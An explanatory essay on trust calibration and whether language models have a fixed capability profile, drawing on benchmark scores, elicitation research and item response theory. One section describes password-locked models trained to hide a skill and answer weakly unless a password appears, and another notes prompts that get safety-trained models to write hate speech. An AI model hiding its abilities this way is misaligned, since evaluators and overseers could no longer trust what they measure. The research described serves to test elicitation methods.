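# Is there a fixed true capability profile against which users of language models can be calibrated?

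## Capability, elicitation and calibrated trust

Trust calibration is the degree to which a person's expectations of a machine match what the machine can do. Engineers and psychologists first studied it in pilots and plant operators. Researchers now apply the idea to people who use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user who expects more than the system can do overtrusts it, and a user who expects less undertrusts it. Judging whether a user does either requires knowing what the system can do. This is hard to establish for a language model, because the same model performs very differently depending on the wording of the request, the software around it, the amount of computation it is allowed and the person using it. Some researchers think that a fixed capability profile, a list of how well the model does on each kind of task, underlies this variation.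 Others deny that such a profile exists, or think that users don't need one.

Two puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3 show the difficulty. This benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. A score of 100% means finishing every level in about as few moves as a good human player. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, reports that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game TR87 without tools or special software, which is roughly what a chat window offers. Inside a program called the Duke harness, it scored 97.1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a similar program, in which a model writes and runs Python code in a live session and treats each game as a coding problem. On another game, BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% both with and without the Duke harness.

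Suppose a user watched Opus 4.6 fail at TR87 in the plain version and concluded that the model cannot play it. The user would be right about the next attempt in the same window, but would underestimate by 97 points what the model can do with the right software. The same conclusion about BP35 would be right in both versions, though a third harness might change that.

The benchmark's designers concluded from these results that the model could perceive the games well enough, since it won when given the right handcrafted strategy. They decided to keep such scores off their official leaderboard, reasoning that scores achieved with a harness built for these games partly measure the intelligence of the people who built it.

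### What goes into a score

A *model* is one particular version of a trained network. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are models, and a later release under a similar name is a different model. The *prompt* is the text the model receives. For the official ARC-AGI-3 runs, it was five sentences long and began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It gave no rules or strategy hints.

A *scaffold*, or *harness*, is the software around the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) lists its jobs as perception, memory, tool use, recovery and compute allocation. A model can read only so much text at once, so on a long task the scaffold has to manage memory by dropping or shortening older material.

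The choice of scaffold alone can determine whether a model succeeds. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) built short artificial tasks in which a model was given a fact early on and needed it later to pick one of ten options. When the scaffold kept the full history, gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, picked correctly in all 200 episodes. When the scaffold discarded the oldest turns, the model was correct in only 15 of 200 (7.5%), close to chance. If the model could look the fact up again, discarding turns added some work but did not reduce its success rate. Adding one sentence to the prompt, inviting the model to repeat any information to carry forward, raised the success rate from 7.5% to 28.5%.

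*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. More effort didn't always raise the score, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort. Effort made little difference under another harness, which preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With that harness, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings.

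An *inference budget* is the computing a model may use on a task, not counting its training. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The usual limit on the benchmark of medical conversations is about 16,000 tokens. The paper compares testing a model on a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, since the model may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

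More computing and better software can each raise a model's score, though people often change both at once. OpenAI separated their effects, more or less by accident, when it investigated the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old moves instead of dropping them, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model wrote about a sixth as many tokens, so a larger token budget cannot explain the gain.

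*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, whether by prompting, tools, scaffolds, larger budgets or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between performance in ordinary use and performance under the best elicitation anyone has tried. If the plain version counts as ordinary use and the Duke harness as the best attempt, the gap for Opus 4.6 was 97.1 points on TR87 and zero on BP35. Because the gap is measured against the best attempt so far, further attempts can widen it but never narrow it, as long as ordinary use stays the same. McFadyen and colleagues therefore present their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can draw out of a model.

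The *set-up* is everything that an evaluator holds fixed while measuring: model version, prompt, scaffold, reasoning effort, budget and user. *Capability* is what a model can reliably do. That definition leaves open whether a capability belongs to the model alone or to the model in some set-up.

### Lee and See's account of calibrated trust

The standard account of calibrated trust is older than language models. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. In one of its cases, an Airbus A320 crashed after its pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over. In another, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing the benefit of them.

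Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) report in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that research on trust in AI uses this definition most. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Lee and See draw it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. The two match on the diagonal, and the region above it is overtrust. Lee and See call the region below it distrust. However, in an experiment with 1,485 participants, Scharowski and colleagues found that answers to the most common trust questionnaire fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than a single scale running from one to the other. "Undertrust" is therefore the safer word for the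 lower region, since a person may expect too little of a system without actively distrusting it.

A single match between trust and capability could be luck, so Lee and See add two notions. One is *resolution*, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who expects roughly 70% success from every system, when the true rates run from 30% to 95%, has poor resolution, even though the expectation is correct for a system that succeeds 70% of the time.

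*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. It is functional when a person trusts one mode or subfunction more than another, as a user might trust a chatbot to translate a letter but not to add a column of figures. It is temporal when trust changes with the system's capability over time, including changes in capability caused by a new situation.

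This account suited the machines it was based on. A controller in a pasteurisation plant has one job, which its designers know. An engineer can count its faults over a trial period, and the resulting fault rate applies to every operator until somebody alters the equipment. Reliability was even easier to establish in the laboratory, where experimenters could set the fault rate themselves. Lee and See cite studies that estimate the reliability below which operators' trust declines quickly at 90%, 70% and 60%. To make such estimates, researchers must know the machine's reliability independently of what the operator thinks.

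Lee and See write that automation may perform well in some circumstances and not in others, and they advise designers to show operators how past performance depended on the situation. In one study they cite, training air traffic controllers in when a decision aid was reliable made their trust in it more appropriate. But such operators meet a limited range of situations, which somebody can test and teach, and they don't rebuild the machine for each job. Users of language models bring tasks that no developer listed in advance. They, or the company whose product they use, also choose the prompt, the tools and the budget, which comes close to rebuilding the machine for each job.

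The older wording has nevertheless carried over. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on automated driving, describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's "objective capabilities". *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) refers to an AI's "actual capabilities", although the method it proposes compares how likely the AI and the person are each to be right in a given case.

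### Trust and reliance

Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is an action, such as accepting an answer or handing over a task. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts the automation may still not use it because there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

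In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI coding assistants but adopt them anyway. They criticise studies in their field that count how often programmers accept suggestions and label the result trust. A programmer might correctly expect suggestions to be right six times in ten and still accept every one, knowing that an automatic test will catch the failures. Acceptance records alone therefore do not reveal overtrust, and researchers have to measure belief and behaviour separately.

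### The disputed term

The belief side of the comparison fits in a short formula:

*M = E − R*

Here *E* is the performance the user expects on a task, *R* is the reference point (the performance that the expectation should match), and *M* is the miscalibration. A positive *M* is overtrust, a negative *M* is undertrust, and zero is calibration. The formula covers only the part of Lee and See's notion of trust to which claims about capability are relevant. Their notion also rests on how a machine works and what its designers intended it to do.

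Measuring *E* raises the familiar problems of asking people what they think, but measuring *R* raises different ones. The table compares a hypothetical user's expectation that GPT-6 Astra will score 50% on ARC-AGI-3 with three of the scores that ARC Prize published for the model. The "provider adapter" is the harness that preserves earlier reasoning.

| Set-up taken as the reference point | *R* | *M* when *E* is 50% |
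|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, low effort | 17.5% | +32.5 points (overtrust) |
| Standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% | −12.7 points (undertrust) |
| Provider adapter, high effort | 99.9% | −49.9 points (undertrust) |

The user's belief is the same in every row, and so is the model. Only the choice of reference point turns overtrust into undertrust.

For a task *k* in a set-up *s*, miscalibration is *M(k, s) = E(k, s) − R(k, s)*. Nobody seriously disputes that *R(k, s)* exists, since an evaluator can fix the set-up, run the task many times and count the successes. The disagreement is over whether there is a capability profile in the strong sense, which would be a list of values *R(k)*, one for each kind of task, that don't depend on the set-up. People tend to form beliefs of this kind, such as that a model is good at law or bad at arithmetic, without specifying a scaffold or a token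 limit.

There are four main views on what should serve as *R*. The first is that a model already has its capabilities and elicitation uncovers them, so the reference point is performance under the best elicitation available. The second is that a stable latent trait lies behind the varying scores, and evaluators infer it from the pattern of successes and failures, as examiners infer a student's ability from their answers. The third is that capability belongs to a model in a particular set-up, so *R* is undefined until someone specifies the set-up. The fourth is that users need no profile, and their expectations should match the chance that a particular output is right, or that relying on it will lead to a better decision.

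## The view that elicitation uncovers a capability the model already has

On the first view, Opus 4.6 could play TR87 all along. Its high score inside the Duke harness reflected its ability, and the test without the harness, on which it scored zero, was a poor measure of that ability. The best argument for this view is that the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, don't change between prompts. So if a model succeeds under one prompt and fails under another, the network already contained whatever the success required of it, and the failing prompt did not bring it out.

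Some changes that raise scores cannot have taught the model anything about the subject being tested, because they alter only the formatting of the prompt. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a 2023 finding by Sclar and colleagues that the accuracy of several open models moved by up to 76 percentage points when only the formatting changed. It also cites a report by Anthropic that small changes, such as relabelling multiple-choice options from (A) to (1) or adding an extra space, could move accuracy by about 5 points.

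It follows that success and failure are not equally good evidence. If a model succeeds reliably in one set-up, it can do the task. If it fails in a hundred, a better prompt may still exist. The natural reference point is then the best success rate in any set-up that counts:

*R(k) = max R(k, s)*

This number would not depend on which set-up an evaluator chose, so a list of such numbers would be a fixed capability profile. Evaluators can only know a lower bound on each number, because they cannot try every set-up.

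This view needs a rule for separating what the model did from what the set-up did for it. A prompt can contain the answer, and a harness can contain a program that solves the task. If these set-ups count, every model scores 100% on almost everything. The fact that the weights are unchanged doesn't rule such set-ups out, since it shows only that the network contributed something to the success, possibly very little.

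### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the old philosophical idea that a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. In their version, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which, across test questions, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. They shorten this to saying that the model would succeed if it "tried", but they don't mean that it has intentions.

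To apply the definition, an evaluator first has to specify what counts as doing X by choosing a set of questions and a rule for success. If X is adding two-digit numbers, each question is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output is their sum. The questions should resemble the ones users will ask.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function, which takes in a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, any content filter and any tools. Their running example is a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He would do worse in a badly lit room, but he would still have the ability. On their account, a bad prompt likewise worsens a model's performance without removing its capability.

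Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary between a model and the software around it is largely a convention. If evaluators hold some piece of software fixed in every test, they may as well treat it as part of the model. When a scaffold chains many model calls together in complex ways, Harding and Sharadin would call the result a new model.

The clause about trying excludes lucky or irrelevant successes. Without it, a model would count as having an ability whenever it succeeded reliably under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work on this assumption. Their counterexample is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that replies "57" has given the right sum without adding anything. The same problem occurs in real evaluations. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so its correct answers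 were poor evidence that it could reason about causes. BERT, a much older model, did well on tests of logical inference largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying. The evaluator changes something in the prompt that matters to the task and checks that the output changes, then changes something that doesn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. Outputs that fail either check don't count as attempts, and the evaluator discards them.

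A single success is not enough to show that a model has a capability, because even a program that picks words at random will occasionally produce a correct answer. How reliably a model must succeed depends on the capability, and for something like writing hate speech, even a rare success may be a concern. The number of outputs the evaluator has discarded also matters. If a model attempts only a narrow range of the questions, its successes there are weak evidence about the rest.

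In the addition example, suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions of the form "What is 23 + 34?", each with a different pair of two-digit numbers. The model answers 57 to this question. The answer becomes 58 when the evaluator changes 23 to 24, and stays 57 when the evaluator asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. The output counts as an attempt because it changes with the numbers but not with the wording. If 90 of the 100 outputs pass both checks and 88 of those 90 are correct, the model succeeds in about 98% of its attempts.

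The evaluator also tries the prompt that begins "Whatever I ask, output 57". The model again answers 57 to 23 + 34, but it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the evaluator discards the output. If 98% is reliable enough for the purpose, the model can add two-digit numbers, because the definition requires only one suitable set of background conditions.

A model that attempts the task but makes mistakes can still pass the test, as it should. For example, a model that never carried the ten would answer 52 to 27 + 35. It would answer 53 if 27 became 28, and still 52 if the evaluator rephrased the original question, so it is attempting addition even though its answers are wrong.

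The definition also helps explain what different elicitation methods do. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt makes a model more likely to attempt the intended task. Asking it to reason step by step improves its chance of succeeding when it does attempt the task. Safety training mostly reduces attempts. A model trained to refuse requests for hate speech can still write it, and users sometimes find prompts that get it to do so.

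Safety training also raises an objection. If it worked so well that no prompt ever led the model to attempt hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and by the definition, it would then have an ability that nobody could ever observe. Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, with availability measured by how probable the relevant outputs are. This deals with the case but makes ability partly a matter of degree.

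The discarded outputs cause a more serious problem for calibration. In the worked example, the model was right in 98% of its attempts but gave the correct sum on only 88 of the 100 questions. A user who expected 98% would overtrust it by 10 percentage points, even though the evaluator had measured the capability correctly. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by defining a narrower, *deployment-specific* ability. To measure it, the evaluator holds fixed everything a user cannot change, which in a web chat is everything except the prompt. A perfect content filter would remove a deployment-specific ability but leave the general one intact.

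The same analysis applies to Opus 4.6 and TR87. The model lacks the deployment-specific ability in a plain chat window. It has the general ability if the Duke harness counts as a background condition, but may not have it if adding the harness counts as making a new model. By Harding and Sharadin's own account, the choice between these two descriptions is a convention.

### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

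Under any definition of capability, how often a failed test hides a real skill and how good evaluators are at finding one are empirical questions. Ordinary evaluation cannot answer them. When an elicitation method fails to raise a score, the evaluator cannot tell whether the method is weak or the skill is absent, because there is no independent record of what the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose hidden skills they already knew.

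The researchers trained each model on examples that showed a strong answer when the prompt contained a password and, when it didn't, the kind of answer a much weaker model would give. The finished model looked weak to anyone without the password, but the researchers could enter it and measure what the model could really do. They could then use that score as the ground truth and judge each elicitation method by how close it came without the password.

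The tasks were programming problems, competition mathematics, finding faults in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. All the methods involved *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and the training reinforces the correct ones.

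A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and mathematics, and 512 did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

Other conditions gave worse results. When models were fine-tuned on reference answers for finding faults in code, they scored well below their level with the password. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations they received. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill on programming and fault-finding if the model's visible answers were good enough at the start. It did worse on mathematics when the visible answers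 were very poor, because the model rarely produced a correct solution for the training to reinforce.

One result is particularly hard to explain as teaching. Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked a single model on both programming and mathematics. Demonstrations from one subject raised the model's performance on the other, in some cases even when each subject had its own password. Solved programming problems contain little competition mathematics, so it is more plausible that the demonstrations undid a general tendency to answer badly.

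These experiments show that a model can fail on every ordinary prompt and still have the full skill. They also show that a serious attempt at elicitation can fall well short without the evaluator noticing. An evaluator who had only Llama 7B's demonstrations would have seen a respectable improvement and might have stopped there. But the locking itself had trained each model to give strong answers when the password was present, and a skill that training had never brought out might be harder to elicit. Small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The experiments also don't show how often models that haven't been locked fail at tasks they have the skill to do.

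### How small a change is enough

A natural model has no password, so researchers need some other sign that a skill was already present. One candidate is the size of the change that brings the skill out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) compares a model that has had only its initial training on large amounts of text with a version that has also been fine-tuned on a task, with every parameter free to change. The researchers then fine-tuned the first version while letting only a small number of randomly chosen parameters change. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the two versions, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

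This suggests that the skill was already there, because 100 parameters can store very little. At the common precision of 32 bits, they hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is about enough for a short paragraph of text. A general method for solving mathematics problems is unlikely to fit. The researchers also chose the parameters at random, so they had not selected the ones where the skill was stored. The rest of the network, which did not change, must have supplied most of the skill, and the few trained parameters directed the network to the task.

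The result is weaker than it first sounds because some of the recovered half could be the model learning to give an answer at all. A model that has only had its initial training continues whatever text it receives, and may respond to an exam question with another exam question. Fine-tuning changes the form of the reply, among other things, and adjusting a few parameters may be enough for that.

Counting parameters is also a crude way to measure how much a model has learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information directly. Their unit is the bit of surprise. If a model gave the correct answer a probability of one half, the answer carries one bit of surprise, and if it gave it a quarter, two bits. As training proceeds, they record the model's surprise at each new example just before it learns from it,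 and subtract the average surprise of the finished model on fresh examples:

*EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the surprise at example *i*, *L* is the finished model's average surprise, and *EDL* (excess description length) is the amount of generally useful information the model took from its training examples.

Two models might learn to answer yes-or-no questions from 100 examples, both starting at a loss of 1 bit per question, which is equivalent to guessing, and ending at 0.1. One drops to 0.1 after three examples, so its EDL is 3 × 0.9, or 2.7 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100, with an average excess of about 0.45 bits, so its EDL is about 45 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model probably already had the skill, while the second had to learn it.

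One example can have such a large effect because it may show the model what the task is. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?" A model that can already produce any of them needs only one example to learn which is wanted, so in elicitation the information gained per example falls from the start. If the model lacks the skill, it has to learn the skill's parts, and examples may help little until it has seen most of them. The information gained per example can then rise before it falls.

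The best evidence for the measure comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what a model knew. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model multiplication in different notation, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses the same measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's best performance. The models that Donoway and colleagues list have at most 14 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest models.

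### Where eliciting becomes teaching

The first view depends on a distinction between bringing out a skill the model already has and giving it a new one. Hints, tools and extensive fine-tuning make that distinction hard to draw.

Greenblatt and colleagues propose that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability. If the task is to translate single words from French into English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Those two cases are easy, but the criterion doesn't settle whether a prompt with a ten-word glossary or a note on false friends is reasonable.

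Harding and Sharadin's test for trying can help show whether a model already had a capability or relied on what the prompt supplied. An evaluator could alter the dictionary so that *chien* means "cat". If the model now translates *chien* as "cat", it was looking the word up, and its correct answers with the original dictionary were no evidence that it knew French. The evaluator no longer has to judge whether the prompt was reasonable. Looking words up is also a skill, and someone who only wants a letter translated may not care whether the model did that or knew French.

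An evaluator can also use hints to find which part of a task a model cannot do. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, measures how well a model performs a step with no help, with correct results from earlier steps, and with false results from those steps. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a question about a chart. If it answers correctly once it is given the right numbers, it can reason about them and had probably misread the chart. The hint has revealed a narrower capability than answering questions about charts.

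The same reasoning applies to Opus 4.6 and the puzzle games. Its success with a handcrafted strategy is good evidence that it can perceive the game and carry out a strategy, but much weaker evidence that it can find the strategy, which is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The claim that Opus 4.6 could play TR87 all along is therefore better supported if it means that the model could carry out a strategy than if it means that the model could find one.

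The sources disagree more openly about tools. Greenblatt and colleagues say that tools and scaffolds can expand a model's capabilities, and they exclude such gains from their experiments. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, advises evaluators to supply the best scaffold and tools available, including a command line. Much of this disagreement comes from the evaluators' different purposes. METR wants to know what could happen if people used the model with everything available to them. Harding and Sharadin distinguish claims about what people can do with a model from claims about the model alone. For example, inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware using a model even if the model cannot create malware itself.

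A defender of the first view can reply that a tool rarely does everything. A model that multiplies ten-digit numbers with a calculator still has to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication, enter the right numbers and use the result. The defender can credit the model with those abilities and the calculator with the multiplication. This is a fair answer, but it changes the entry in the capability profile from "good at arithmetic" to "good at arithmetic with a calculator", which includes part of the set-up.

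What fine-tuning reveals about the original model depends on how much training was needed. With enough examples, training can give a network many skills it never had, so success after heavy fine-tuning is little evidence about the original model. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned model as strictly a different model, but they accept that a skill produced by a small amount of training is indirect evidence that the original had it. They suggest measuring how hard the skill was to elicit by the amount of computing needed. Donoway and colleagues' measure, in bits, is more precise.

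Neither measure yields a sharp boundary. The EDL of a task depends on the training method as well as the model, so two laboratories could get different values for the same skill. Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning, and extending it to reinforcement learning would need further theory. They also found that fine-tuning a small set of parameters starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when training elicits a capability, and at 1 bit or more when it teaches one. They say these observed thresholds still lack a theoretical explanation.

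A defender of this view can accept that the boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one is vague, because many cases are clear. The model already had a skill that appears after one demonstration, but it probably lacked one that takes thousands of worked solutions to build up. In intermediate cases, it is true to some degree that the model already had the skill, and a capability profile would have to record how much elicitation the skill took.

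### The UK AI Security Institute's protocol

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, has built this view into its procedures. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines these experiments as ones that "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities so that evaluators can understand its capability profile. The institute worries mainly about underestimating what skilled or malicious users could do. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

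Elicitation methods include prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a Python interpreter, generating several answers and choosing the best, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise each other's work. UK AISI has found that raising the compute limit also changes the capability it measures.

The protocol is a checklist. Evaluators establish a baseline so that they can tell how much the elicitation added. They choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They look for and fix egregious failures, since a model that gets the format of a command wrong may never reach the problem it is meant to solve. Then they try the prompting techniques that might help. They record both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed attempts.

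The checklist also warns against data leakage, which can blur the line between eliciting and teaching. If evaluators refine a prompt on the same problems they later use for scoring, the prompt can end up containing advice about those particular problems, and the final score will then partly measure the evaluators' own work. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some problems back for the final test, and they don't need a theory of what a capability is to do so.

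Other bodies have adopted similar practices. NAAIMES (2026), an international network that publishes guidance for independent evaluators, includes elicitation experiments among the steps of running an evaluation. METR's guidelines set a minimum for elicitation that includes fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. They also distinguish failures that more elicitation would probably fix from those it probably wouldn't. METR describes its advice as reasoned guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment.

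AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that techniques often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. This makes models hard to compare. A prompt that suits one model may work badly for another, so giving both the same prompt can be unfair. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the best conditions for each model separately, but then a model can score higher because the evaluators understood it better or spent longer on it.

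The institute also varies its elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly compares the evaluators' labour and skill with those of the people in question to judge whether an evaluation sets an upper limit on what those people could get out of a model. A single model therefore has one measured level for a novice and another for a well-funded team. A government worried about the worst case has good reason to use the highest level. Someone typing into a chat window lacks the team's tools and practice, and would overtrust the model if they expected the team's results.

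## The view that a stable trait lies behind varying scores

A pupil scores 58% on one mathematics paper, 71% on an easier one a week later, and 49% on a third after a bad night's sleep. Examiners treat these marks as evidence about the pupil's mathematical ability, which they can't observe directly. They estimate it by allowing for luck and for the difficulty of each paper, rather than by taking the best mark. On the second view, a language model's scores deserve the same treatment. They vary with the prompt, the scaffold and the budget, but this variation doesn't show that the model has no capability profile.

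Psychologists call a quantity inferred in this way a *latent trait*. No single score serves as the reference point here, unlike in the elicitation view, which uses the best score in any set-up. Evaluators can use the trait and a task's difficulty to predict a success rate, then check the prediction on tasks they didn't use to estimate the trait. If a model's results on half the tasks didn't help predict its results on the other half, there would be no reason to believe in the trait.

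### Item response theory

The standard mathematics for such estimates is *item response theory*, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its simple form, each test-taker has an ability, *θ*, and each question (or item) has a difficulty, *b*:

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

The slope, *a*, controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance approaches 100% for someone far above that level and 0% for someone far below it.

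Suppose model A has an ability of 1 and model B an ability of 0, and the slope is 1 throughout. The formula gives these success rates on three tasks:

| Task | Difficulty | Model A (*θ* = 1) | Model B (*θ* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 88% | 73% |
| Medium | 1 | 50% | 27% |
| Hard | 3 | 12% | 5% |

A leads B by 15 points on the easy task, 23 on the medium one and 7 on the hard one, but the gap in ability is the same each time, and A's odds of success are always about 2.7 times B's. Describing results by ability and difficulty reduces the amount of data needed, and the reduction grows with the number of models and tasks. For 100 models and 1,000 tasks, 1,100 numbers (100 abilities and 1,000 difficulties) would replace 100,000 separate success rates.

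An evaluator sees only successes and failures, and estimates the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. The models do not all have to attempt the same tasks. If a third model attempts only the medium task and succeeds 27% of the time, its estimated ability is 0, and the formula predicts that it will succeed 73% of the time on the easy task. If it succeeds only 30% of the time there, either the estimated difficulties are wrong or the two tasks require different abilities.

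Tasks that a model sometimes passes are the most useful for estimating its ability. A model that fails every attempt could be just short of the level needed or far below it. Opus 4.6's scores of zero on TR87 and BP35 without a harness are therefore weak evidence of how close it was to being able to play either game.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. Different benchmarks rank models in similar ways, which is one reason to think that a single number might summarise a model. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

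In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model's expected score rises from 39% to 59% when its ECI rises from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

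Most models have not been tested on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

Ho and colleagues checked how well a single number per model reproduced the scores. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. These are good results for such a simple method, but the researchers had fitted it to the same scores. The percentages therefore measure how well one number summarises known results and may overstate how well it would predict new ones.

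The index also leaves out much of the variation between set-ups. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, explains that when a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch keeps only the highest. The index therefore estimates a trait from something close to best performance, in line with the elicitation view. Its good fit is evidence that a model's scores are consistent across tasks, but it provides little evidence on whether they would be consistent across set-ups. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the set-ups behind the scores often differ from those in commercial products.

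### METR's time horizon

An index value of 150 is only meaningful to someone who knows the scale. METR replaces the estimated difficulty of a task with a more familiar measure, the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, on which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The horizon is not how long the model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

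To find the human times, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each model on each task several times and fits a curve:

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope. This is the formula from item response theory with the logarithm of *h* as the ability and the logarithm of *t* as the difficulty. Setting the probability to *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

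*p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)*

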